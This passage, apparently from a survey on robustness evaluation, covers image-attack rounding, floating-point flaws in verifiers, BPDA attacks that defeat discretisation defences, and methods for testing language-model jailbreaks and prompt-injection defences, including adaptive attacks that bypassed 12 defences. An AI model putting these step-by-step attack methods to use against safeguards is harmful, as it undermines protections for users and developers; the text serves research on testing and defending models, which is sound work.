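Other recent attacks search over real numbers and convert to integers at the end. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack on a system that plans movements from camera pictures. The attack runs 100 ordinary PGD steps, then 20 more in which each value moves by whole levels, so that saving the picture loses nothing. This takes about half a second per picture. *Fast LapSum* (2026) includes an attack that may replace the colours of only a fixed number of pixels, and it counts a success only after rounding to 8-bit colour. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) presents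 an attack on AI agents that operate computers, and reports only results from images saved as 8-bit PNG files.

Saving the images before measuring the effect can still change a result noticeably. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 120,000 attack attempts at a limit of 8/255 on models that answer questions about images. After saving, 7,370 of the altered images (6.1%) were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. In 328 cases the search had found nothing usable, but in the other 7,042 it had found a change that rounding then removed. A tester who measured the effect on the real-valued images would have included those 7,042 changes, even though no 8-bit file contains them.

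### Proofs about real numbers and integer images

A proof of robustness is sound if it never declares an unsafe image safe. Such a proof usually covers every real-valued input within distance ε, including the integer images. But a classifier can be robust on all of those integer images without being robust over the real numbers. For example, if it mislabels a picture only when one pixel value lies between 100.3 and 100.7, no integer image can trigger the error.

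For a given test set and budget, this puts four measurements in order:

$$\text{proved safe}\ \le\ \text{robust on real inputs}\ \le\ \text{robust on integer images}\ \le\ \text{survive integer attacks}$$

Accuracy under a real-valued attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy over real-valued inputs, but not on robust accuracy over integer images. If a developer claims robustness only for integer images, a real-valued adversarial example does not refute the claim until someone converts it into a valid image file that is within the budget and still misclassified.

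The gaps between levels can make a proof slightly easier. A distance of 0.031 is 7.905 levels, so an integer image within that distance of an original is at most 7 levels away. To protect every such image, a verifier only has to cover real-valued inputs up to 7/255, or 0.0275. A proof at 0.031 does not cover a test at 8/255, which is about 0.0314.

Rounding can also invalidate the counterexamples that verifiers return. A complete verifier should either prove that an image is safe or produce an adversarial example. When Duan and colleagues rounded these examples on MNIST, the success rate of the verifier Planet fell from 100% to 46%, and that of MIPVerify from 42% to zero. Both verifiers search over real-valued inputs, and a counterexample that fails after rounding doesn't show whether an adversarial integer image exists. Verifiers that are complete for the network alone are therefore incomplete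 for the classifier as a whole.

### Finite precision in verified networks

Proofs normally assume exact arithmetic, while computers store real numbers as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. If a computer kept three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would be rounded back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a network adds up millions of products, and different programs add them in different orders. If a proof shows that the true class leads by only a tiny amount, rounding errors can reverse the label.

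Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases deliberately. They used MIPVerify and networks trained to resist PGD:

1. Darken a test picture until MIPVerify can only just prove it safe. Multiplying the brightness by a factor less than 0.0000001 smaller makes the proof fail.
2. Find the permitted change that leaves the true class with the smallest lead.
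3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches, keeping those that reduce the lead further, until the network gives a wrong label.

The researchers tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest GPU implementation, which also has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and another GPU implementation for 8. Whether a proof holds can therefore depend on which implementation runs the network.

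These images cannot be stored as ordinary 8-bit files, because darkening by an arbitrary factor produces fractional pixel values and the final changes are about 20,000 times smaller than one 8-bit pixel level. A website that accepts only such files would never receive them. The proofs were still wrong, because they claimed to cover every real-valued input within the limit.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered MNIST digits rather than darkened ones. They moved each digit towards the decision boundary in tiny steps until the label flipped, measured the distance, and used a verifier to check whether the network was safe within that distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units as safe for 1,531 of 9,671 digits (15.83%). β-CROWN, another verifier, did so for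 53 of 2,078 digits on a much smaller network.

Some of these failures may come from measuring distance, which also involves rounding. Jin and colleagues tested linear classifiers under two rules. The weak rule requires the computed distance to be within the proven limit, while the strong rule requires an upper bound on the true distance to be within it. The highest success rate against a trained classifier was 23.24% under the weak rule and 0.16% under the strong one. They tested neural networks only under the weak rule, so the 15.83% may include many changes whose true size is slightly over the limit.

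Both research teams reject leaving a small safety margin, such as proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because nobody knows in advance how large the errors will be. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which a margin of 0.1 was not enough. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain the exact value. On the three-digit computer, 100.8 would become the range from 100 to 101. The verifier then reports the lowest distance in the final range. Their attacks on randomly generated linear classifiers had succeeded about half the time under the weak rule, but never succeeded after this change.

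For neural networks, the ranges must also cover errors from the program that runs the network, so Jia and Rinard want verifiers to specify which programs their results apply to. They also suggest restricting a network's weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible errors, rounding the result to the nearest permitted value removes the errors completely.

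### False certificates for integer images

With randomised smoothing, floating-point errors can produce a false guarantee even for integer images. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed this with a classifier they designed for the purpose. The mathematical guarantee relies on the noisy copies of two similar images being hard to tell apart, but in floating-point arithmetic the last digits of a noisy value can reveal which number the noise was added to.

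Their simplest classifier looks at a single pixel value x. It subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. For noisy copies of 210/255, this is almost always true. For noisy copies of 0, rounding changes the result more than half the time, so the vote goes to the other class. With 100,000 copies and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the standard calculation shows that at least 99.4% of the noisy copies of 210/255 get class 1. It therefore guarantees class 1 within a distance of 1.26, although the value 0, only 0.82 away, gets the other class.

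The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values of each CIFAR-10 test image by one level, an ℓ2 change of less than 0.09. A classifier built in the same way for the original image gave the altered image a different label, although its guarantee covered ℓ2 changes of up to about 3.8. Both are valid integer images, so restricting inputs to such images does not rule out this failure.

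Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the usual guarantees and corrected ones for the image classifiers they tested. They worry that a dishonest company could build the trick into a product to pass a robustness inspection on known test images. They propose a corrected form of randomised smoothing that remains sound in floating-point arithmetic. It adds almost no computing time for integer images, so they recommend it whenever the inputs are images.

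## Defences that discretise their inputs

Saving an adversarial image rounds its pixel values, which may undo the attack. Several research groups have tried to use this effect as a defence by rounding pixel values to far fewer levels before passing them to the network.

### How coarse rounding erases and enlarges changes

Ordinary image files use 8 bits for each value. With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rounding step is

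$$g(x)=\frac{\text{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

With 2 bits, the four levels are 0, 85, 170 and 255 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the thresholds between them are 42.5, 127.5 and 212.5. Suppose an attacker raises two values by 8 steps each.

| Original value | Altered value | Original after rounding | Altered after rounding | Change that reaches the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
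| 125 | 133 | 85 | 170 | 85 |

The first change disappears. The second crosses a threshold and becomes more than ten times as large as the attacker made it.

The number of bits determines how often each outcome occurs. The next table assumes that pixel values are spread evenly over the scale.

| Bits | Levels | Gap between levels | Values that a change of 8 steps can push across a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
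| 1 | 2 | 255 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 19% |
| 3 | 8 | about 36 | 44% |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 94% |

With fewer levels, the attacker can affect fewer values, but each successful change is larger and the picture loses more detail.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used this kind of rounding, called bit-depth reduction, to detect adversarial examples. Their system classifies both the original picture and a "squeezed" copy, adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities to get a score between 0 and 2, and rejects the picture if the score is too high. They set the threshold to wrongly reject about 5% of ordinary pictures. The full system also uses smoothed copies, such as one that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, because rounding does little against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount.

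Rounding worked best on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white. When pixels are rounded to one bit with a threshold of 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot alter the rounded value of any pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8. The classifier's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on examples from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, and fell only from 99.43% to 99.33% on unaltered digits.

On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 84% on examples from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, but only from 15% to 21% on those from the one-step fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method makes larger changes, and its examples survived rounding better, as they do when images are saved to a file. The complete detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet.

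All these figures assume an oblivious attacker. Xu and colleagues warned against using rounding alone, because an attacker who knows about one-bit rounding could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The picture would look uniformly grey to a person, but rounding would turn it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker had chosen. Xu and colleagues expected their detector to catch this, because the network would label the grey picture and its rounded copy differently.

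*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an attacker who knows about the rounding. The attack calculated gradients on the network without the rounding, and checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. It repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest successful change. The attack succeeded on every image tested with 3-bit CIFAR-10 inputs and 1-bit MNIST inputs.

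The attacker had to make larger changes when inputs were rounded. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 norm of the change was 0.945 with rounding and 0.214 without it. But a second attack, which fooled a detector combining rounding and smoothing, needed an average of only 0.601. An image that passes this detector must usually fool the classifier after rounding too, so the first attack had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

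Xu and colleagues replied with a stricter MNIST detector, but the untargeted attack succeeded against it on 68% of digits. When they limited each pixel change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they clipped the changes from an attack designed to minimise ℓ2 distance, and a search designed for the ℓ∞ limit might do much better. They also varied the rounding threshold at random, which reduced the success rate without a pixel limit from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three thresholds at once raised the rate to 46.5%.

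### Backward pass differentiable approximation

He and colleagues had to search indirectly because rounding removes the gradient. With 2-bit pixels, raising a value from 100 to 101 leaves the rounded value at 85, so the slope is zero. At a threshold the rounded value jumps, and the slope is undefined. Write f for the network, g for the rounding and L for the loss. For a single pixel value x, the chain rule gives

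$$\frac{d}{dx}L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=\frac{dL}{dg}\times g'(x)=\frac{dL}{dg}\times 0=0$$

Projected gradient descent follows the sign of this slope, so it never changes the image, even if adversarial examples lie within the perturbation budget.

Athalye and colleagues call their remedy backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), because it runs the real defence forwards and a smooth stand-in backwards. A rounded picture looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The slope of x with respect to itself is 1, and replacing g′(x) with 1 gives, for the current image x̂,

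$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(\hat x)}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient of the network at the rounded picture. An attack on an image classifier therefore works as follows:

1. Round the current image and pass the result to the network.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image.
3. Use that gradient to change the *unrounded* image, and keep the change within the perturbation budget.
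4. Repeat from step 1.

If increasing the value 125 from the earlier example would raise the loss, ordinary PGD still never changes it. BPDA with steps of 2 raises it to 127, which still rounds to 85, and then to 129, which rounds to 170. The first step has no effect on the network, but the attack keeps it in the unrounded image, so small steps can add up until the value crosses the threshold.

The approximate gradient contains no information about where the thresholds are, so the attack wastes some steps on values that cannot reach one.

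The same method works on any layer without a usable gradient if the attacker can find a smooth stand-in with similar output. The special case where the stand-in returns its input unchanged is called the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes. This was much less effective, and against one defence it did not work at all. The attacker is then looking for adversarial examples of a slightly different classifier, and many of them may fail on the real one.

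### Thermometer encoding

If thermometer encoding uses l levels, position k in a pixel value's row of ones and zeros is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, the value 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. The value 0.69 has the same code, but 0.71 has 1111111000. The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the ones and zeros, which gives 0000001111 for 0.66 but carries the same information.

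The developers wanted the network to behave less like a weighted sum, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed that behaviour for adversarial examples. A network's first layer normally multiplies each pixel value by a weight, so its response rises or falls in a straight line as that value changes. Thermometer encoding gives each position in the row its own weight, so the network can learn, for instance, to raise a score when a pixel value increases from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower it when the value increases from 0.6 to 0.7.

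Erasing small changes was therefore not the encoding's main purpose. The encoding changes how the network responds even with 256 levels, which preserve all the information in an integer image. The experiments used 16 levels, with thresholds 0.0625 apart. An attacker who may move a value by 0.031 in either direction can push almost any value across a threshold, except those near black or white.

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00%, the best earlier result, to 79.16%. Ordinary gradient attacks do not work on the encoded input, so the team wrote an attack that searched over the codes, allowed values between valid codes during the search, and converted the result to valid codes at the end. They used seven steps of this attack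 on CIFAR-10 for both training and testing.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, with this smooth stand-in for each position:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

For an input value of 0.66, the first six positions of the stand-in are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the other four are 0. Rounding each number up to a whole number gives the real code. The published formula rounds down, which would turn all ten positions into zeros. The stand-in has a slope of 1 at every position whose threshold the value exceeds, so the attacker gets a usable gradient.

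The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

| Network | Under the developers' attacks | Under Athalye and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 50% | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoded network had 1% accuracy at a perturbation of 0.015, half the limit, so the encoding gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, the encoded network did worse than a network with adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute the worse result to the weak attack used during training.

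In the developers' original black-box test, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, whereas their white-box attack had left it at 80%. The encoded network's robust accuracy was therefore at most 67%, and the 13-point gap already suggested that its gradients were masked.

### Five input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested bit-depth reduction alongside four other ways of cleaning an image:

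- **Cropping and rescaling.** The system cuts 30 random pieces from the picture, enlarges each one and averages the network's predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction.** It rounds each value to 3 bits.
- **JPEG compression.** It saves the picture at quality level 75 out of 100, which discards fine detail.
- **Total variance minimisation.** It drops about half of the pixel values at random, then builds the smoothest picture that fits the rest.
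- **Image quilting.** It rebuilds the picture from 5 by 5 pixel patches, taken from a database of a million patches from unaltered photographs.

On ImageNet, the strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy under attack. Guo and colleagues argued that total variance minimisation and quilting were hard to attack because they have no usable gradient and make random choices. They also criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming too much about the attacker. Yet the attacker in their own "grey-box" tests knew the network's architecture and weights but not that a defence was in place, so these tests did not check whether the missing gradient and random choices made the defences hard to attack.

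Athalye and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the transformations. Against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with "no change" as the stand-in. Against cropping, they averaged over random crops, and against the last two defences they combined both methods. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence, at the smallest perturbation size in the original study. The model gave every altered image the wrong label the attackers had chosen.

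A cleaning step has to leave the picture recognisable, or the classifier can't label it. Treating the step as if it left the picture unchanged is therefore a reasonable approximation, and it gives the attacker a usable gradient.

### When discretisation works

Despite these failures, some defences without a usable gradient may still be useful. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the conditions under which rounding can help. They suspected that evenly spaced levels were part of the problem. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. One-bit rounding turns both into 1, but rounding to either 0.6 or 1 keeps them apart.

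The researchers therefore built codebooks, which are lists of permitted pixel values or colours (codewords) chosen from the training images. One of their methods takes the most common colour, removes all colours within a set distance of it, and repeats until the list is full. The defence then replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. The researchers attacked this defence using BPDA, with a weighted average of the codewords standing in for the replacement step. Nearer codewords had larger weights, so the average approximated that step more closely than leaving the pixel unchanged would.

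| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Codewords | Under attack, no codebook | Under attack, with codebook | Unaltered images, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 2 | 0.00% | 75.35% | 98.81% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarially trained | 2 | 92.72% | 97.24% | 98.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 300 | 4.20% | 7.60% | 91.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 300 | 45.50% | 46.90% | 87.30% |

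The codebook made a large difference on MNIST, but the attack still fooled the ordinary network on nearly a quarter of the digits. That is far more than the 1% in Xu and colleagues' test at the same limit, although their attacker also had to get past a detector. The gains on CIFAR-10 were small, and some may come from the approximate gradients, which make the attack slightly weaker.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the pixel values separate into clusters. In their idealised model, every pixel lies close to one of several true codewords, which are at least 16 units apart. Suppose that each pixel is at most 2 units from its true codeword, and that the codebook's entry for that codeword is off by at most 1 unit. If an attacker moves the pixel by up to 5 units, it is still at most 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 units from the right entry. That is half the gap between true codewords, so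 the attacker can't make the defence choose a different one. The network only has to tolerate the codebook's error of 1 unit, so the defence lets it withstand a change five times as large.

MNIST comes close to this ideal, and the researchers could prove robustness for many of its digits. For each pixel, they listed the codewords that an attacker could reach. If the codewords are 0 and 1, an attacker with a limit of 0.1 can flip only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6. A digit with 20 such pixels has about a million (2²⁰) possible versions after rounding. If the network labels all of them correctly, no attack within the limit can succeed, whatever gradients it uses.

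At a limit of 0.1, this method proved 96.43% of the test digits safe. The best earlier method known to the researchers had proved 94.18%, using a much more complicated procedure. At 0.3, far more pixels can flip, and 95.67% of the digits had too many versions to check. The method proved only 4.31% safe, so the defence's robust accuracy at that limit is between 4.31% and the 97.24% measured under attack.

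The CIFAR-10 training images contain about four million distinct colours, which form no clear clusters. With only two codewords, the ordinary network kept 15.90% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 24.20%. Hundreds of codewords preserve enough detail, but neighbouring codewords are then so close that an attacker can easily switch pixels between them. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could choose among roughly 300²⁷⁶ rounded versions, compared with 2⁴⁷ for the median MNIST digit.

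Discretisation can give different results even on datasets that look similar to MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, one codebook reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 71.53% to 66.52%, while another raised it to 73.63%. Chen and colleagues conclude that discretisation is unlikely to make a weak network robust except on the simplest datasets.

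### Tests of tokenisers and other recent systems

Discretisation now also appears in systems that were not designed as defences. An image tokeniser converts a picture into a sequence of code numbers, called tokens, so that a model built for text can process it. A network turns each part of the picture into a list of numbers, and the tokeniser replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Like pixel rounding, this replacement has zero gradient.

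*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacks such systems with the straight-through estimator and an automatically tuned form of PGD, run for 100 steps. The goal is to move the picture's internal representation as far as possible from the original. This distance can be measured before or after the codebook step. Both choices give the same gradient direction, but measuring before the step produced stronger attacks in nearly all cases. This is probably because the distance after the step changes only when a token changes, so it doesn't show whether the attack is getting closer to a threshold. An evaluator who uses BPDA correctly can therefore still weaken the test by choosing a poor measure of progress.

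Newer defences also face stronger tests than those Guo and colleagues used in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares several defences for tokenisers of medical images, including added noise and further training of the network that produces the codes. The researchers run BPDA on each defended system rather than reusing adversarial examples made for the undefended one. They also run a Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack that they did not use when developing the defences. This attack can reveal a defence that has only adapted to the objective and distance used in its training.

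*QCLR* (2026) adds a discretising step to software that recognises human actions from joint positions. Its developers used BPDA with three gradient-based attacks, including one with the AutoAttack loss, which is designed to avoid vanishing gradients. They also ran BASAR, which needs no gradients. BASAR always finds an input that the software misclassifies eventually, so they measured how much it had to distort joint positions, joint accelerations and bone lengths. These measurements show whether the defence forces the attacker to produce less natural movements, but they can't be compared directly with the success rates of the gradient-based attacks. To check for masked gradients, a tester would also need to run both kinds of attack under the same limit on the size of the change.

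## The same constraints in tests of language models

Developers usually train large language models to refuse certain requests. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides instructions that a developer or another user gave the model. Testers of both usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests for which the attacker gets the forbidden result. As with image classifiers, the rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, but the limits a tester can set on changes to text differ from those for images.

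### Why text has no perturbation budget

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. Tokens with adjacent numbers need not be similar, whereas pixel values of 100 and 101 look almost the same. An attacker therefore can't change a token slightly and can only replace it with another. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰² possible sequences of 20 tokens.

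A tester could limit the number of tokens changed, as an ℓ0 norm does for pixels, but no small distance guarantees that the meaning stays the same. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by one word and give opposite advice, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact.

Jailbreakers also have no original text to preserve. They may write any prompt that gets the answer they want, much like the spammers in Gilmer and colleagues' survey of real attackers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models, therefore compares attacks by effort, measured in model runs, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling answers to it, because in some attacks nearly all the effort goes into one or the other.

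Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a substitute for distance: how ordinary the wording is. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. If C is the number of times a token or pair occurs, the estimated probability that token w follows token v is C(v, w)/C(v), with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then

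$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Perplexity is 100 if every token has a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it. The attacker must keep perplexity below 38,276 in every run of eight tokens, a loose limit chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

When the researchers adapted existing attacks to this limit, the strongest attack's average success rate across ten models fell from 89% to 82%, and its success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 82% to 63%. The limit suits a provider that actually blocks strange wording. It can't fully replace ε because it applies to a single prompt and doesn't measure whether two prompts mean the same thing.

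### Token sequences that nobody can type

Some attacks search over token numbers, but users of a hosted model can send only text. Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens "un", "do" and "undo". The sequence "un", "do" spells "undo", which the tokeniser may turn into the single token "undo". An attack that depends on the two-token version then fails when someone types it, just as some adversarial images fail when someone saves them as files.

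Testers can check for this by converting the tokens to text and back. According to *AdversariaLLM*, earlier tools checked only the attacker's part of the prompt and missed tokens that merge with the surrounding text. In 3,000 attack runs, checking the whole conversation ruled out a further 2% of candidate prompts and affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, this check raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, so those models were less safe than earlier tests had suggested.

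### Tests that alter internal vectors

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and typed text can produce only the roughly 128,000 vectors in the model's table. In an embedding-space attack, the tester may set the numbers in these vectors to any values. This makes a gradient search as easy as it is for pixels, but almost none of the resulting inputs correspond to text that a user could send.

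A successful embedding-space attack therefore doesn't refute a claim that a model resists typed attacks. If a perfect search of all possible vectors found nothing, every typed prompt would be safe too, but real searches can miss attacks. The test represents a real threat when anyone can download the model, since an attacker with the weights can feed it any vectors.

Tampering with a model's internal vectors or weights may also help predict which models will fail under prompts nobody has tried yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that tests using prompts give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. They trained 64 versions of Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology and added one that other researchers had released. On these 65 models, they compared five prompt attacks with six tampering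 attacks.

Models that did worse under embedding-space attacks also tended to do worse under prompt attacks. However, attacks that retrained the weights gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Compared with secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, it did at least as well on 60 models, and the correlations were weaker.

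One method for making a language model forget information looks successful against attackers who can only write prompts, but nearly useless against attackers who have the model's weights. It cut accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%.

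All 65 models came from the same original model, so the correlations may not hold for models with a different origin. In a separate jailbreak experiment with nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation.

### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on language models risks repeating the cycle of weak tests and broken defences seen in research on images. Their position paper describes an attacker by its knowledge, constraints and effort.

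- **Knowledge** ranges from full access to none. Many researchers test commercial models whose workings they can't see. If an attack stops working, they can't tell whether the model improved or the company added a filter, and the tested version may soon disappear.
- **Constraints** make a test realistic and keep it from being trivial. With text, the main remaining constraint is that the attacker must use language.
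- **Effort** covers computing and the complexity of carrying out an attack. Schwinn and colleagues add it to the usual description so that a threat model can reflect real costs.

If an attack fails even when it may change an image without limit, the test is faulty. This check doesn't work for text, because attackers who may write any prompt still often fail without a lot of human work. When they fail, a tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the search for a prompt was poor.

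A successful attack is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, where it means a wrong label. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but certain models do this without any attack because their developers never trained them not to. Their scores therefore reflect that design choice as well as robustness. Many tests also use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and changing the judge can change the result.

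Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend narrower tests on open models, with outcomes that a simple program can check. For example, developers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that fails to find one must be too weak, a check that is otherwise unavailable for text.

The paper also sets out the main objection, that such tests may diverge from real threats. Commercial systems combine a model with filters and user monitoring, and people have found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. Small-perturbation tests on images have the same limitation. A key-hiding test can show which search method is better, but a model that keeps its key secret may still give dangerous advice. Schwinn and colleagues accept this and want simple tests to complement realistic ones.

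### Three levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three attackers. The white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its internal states. One kind of black-box attacker can only send inputs and see a score for every possible token. The most restricted attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

All three may use a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break, so they side with Athalye and colleagues in the dispute over compute budgets. They would accept a defence that takes more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

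Adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

Earlier that year, Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that such re-testing would be rare for language models because it is so expensive. Many contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second* worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still hold for groups with less computing power.

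### One prompt with no second try

The industry consortium MLCommons tests a much weaker attacker. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker cannot see the model's weights or hidden instructions and sends only one prompt, with no chance to adapt it to the model's answer.

The researchers put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then in forms altered by known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the underlying requests and the judge were the same, the rise is evidence that known attacks weaken refusals even when used once, but it does not measure what a persistent attacker could achieve. The 18.65% is also an average over 11 attacks, and the most effective category produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time.

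A small rise doesn't prove that a model is robust either. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge may have misread their answers. If a model is safe only because it doesn't understand the altered requests, it could become less safe as it grows more capable.

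The automated judge adds more uncertainty. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, since a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% unsafe answers even for perfectly safe models. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark than on the labelled examples, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the scores as precise.

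### Equal numbers of attempts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. One common difference is the number of attempts allowed, which matters because an attacker with more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, try to compare attacks fairly. Their attacker sees only the model's text, and every attempt is a separate conversation. They divide 19 attacks into five groups and give all attacks in a group the same number of attempts per harmful request. The limits represent the cost of queries and the risk that a provider notices repeated suspicious requests. A request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

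The table gives averages over six models without added defences, with one row for each group.

| Attempts per request | Plain request, repeated | Strongest attack in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.67% | 49.50% |
| 5 | 22.67% | 38.50% |
| 15 | 30.00% | 59.17% |
| 36 | 34.33% | 92.50% |
| 80 | 36.83% | 76.17% |

Repeating the plain request raised the success rate from 22.67% to 36.83%. Between 5 and 80 attempts, the rate rose from 58% to 98% for Vicuna, an older open model, but only from 5% to 9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The equal limits therefore allow attacks to be ranked within each group, but do not allow an attack with 5 attempts to be ranked against one with 80.

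Luo and Han then tested combinations of defences. The one they recommend for security cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on two older models, and by 100.0% and 96.3% on two newer small models. These figures measure how well the combination stops existing attacks within the stated limits. They are weak evidence that it would stop an adaptive attacker, because Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. The study also covers few of the most advanced models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs.

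### Prompt-injection defences over 500 rounds

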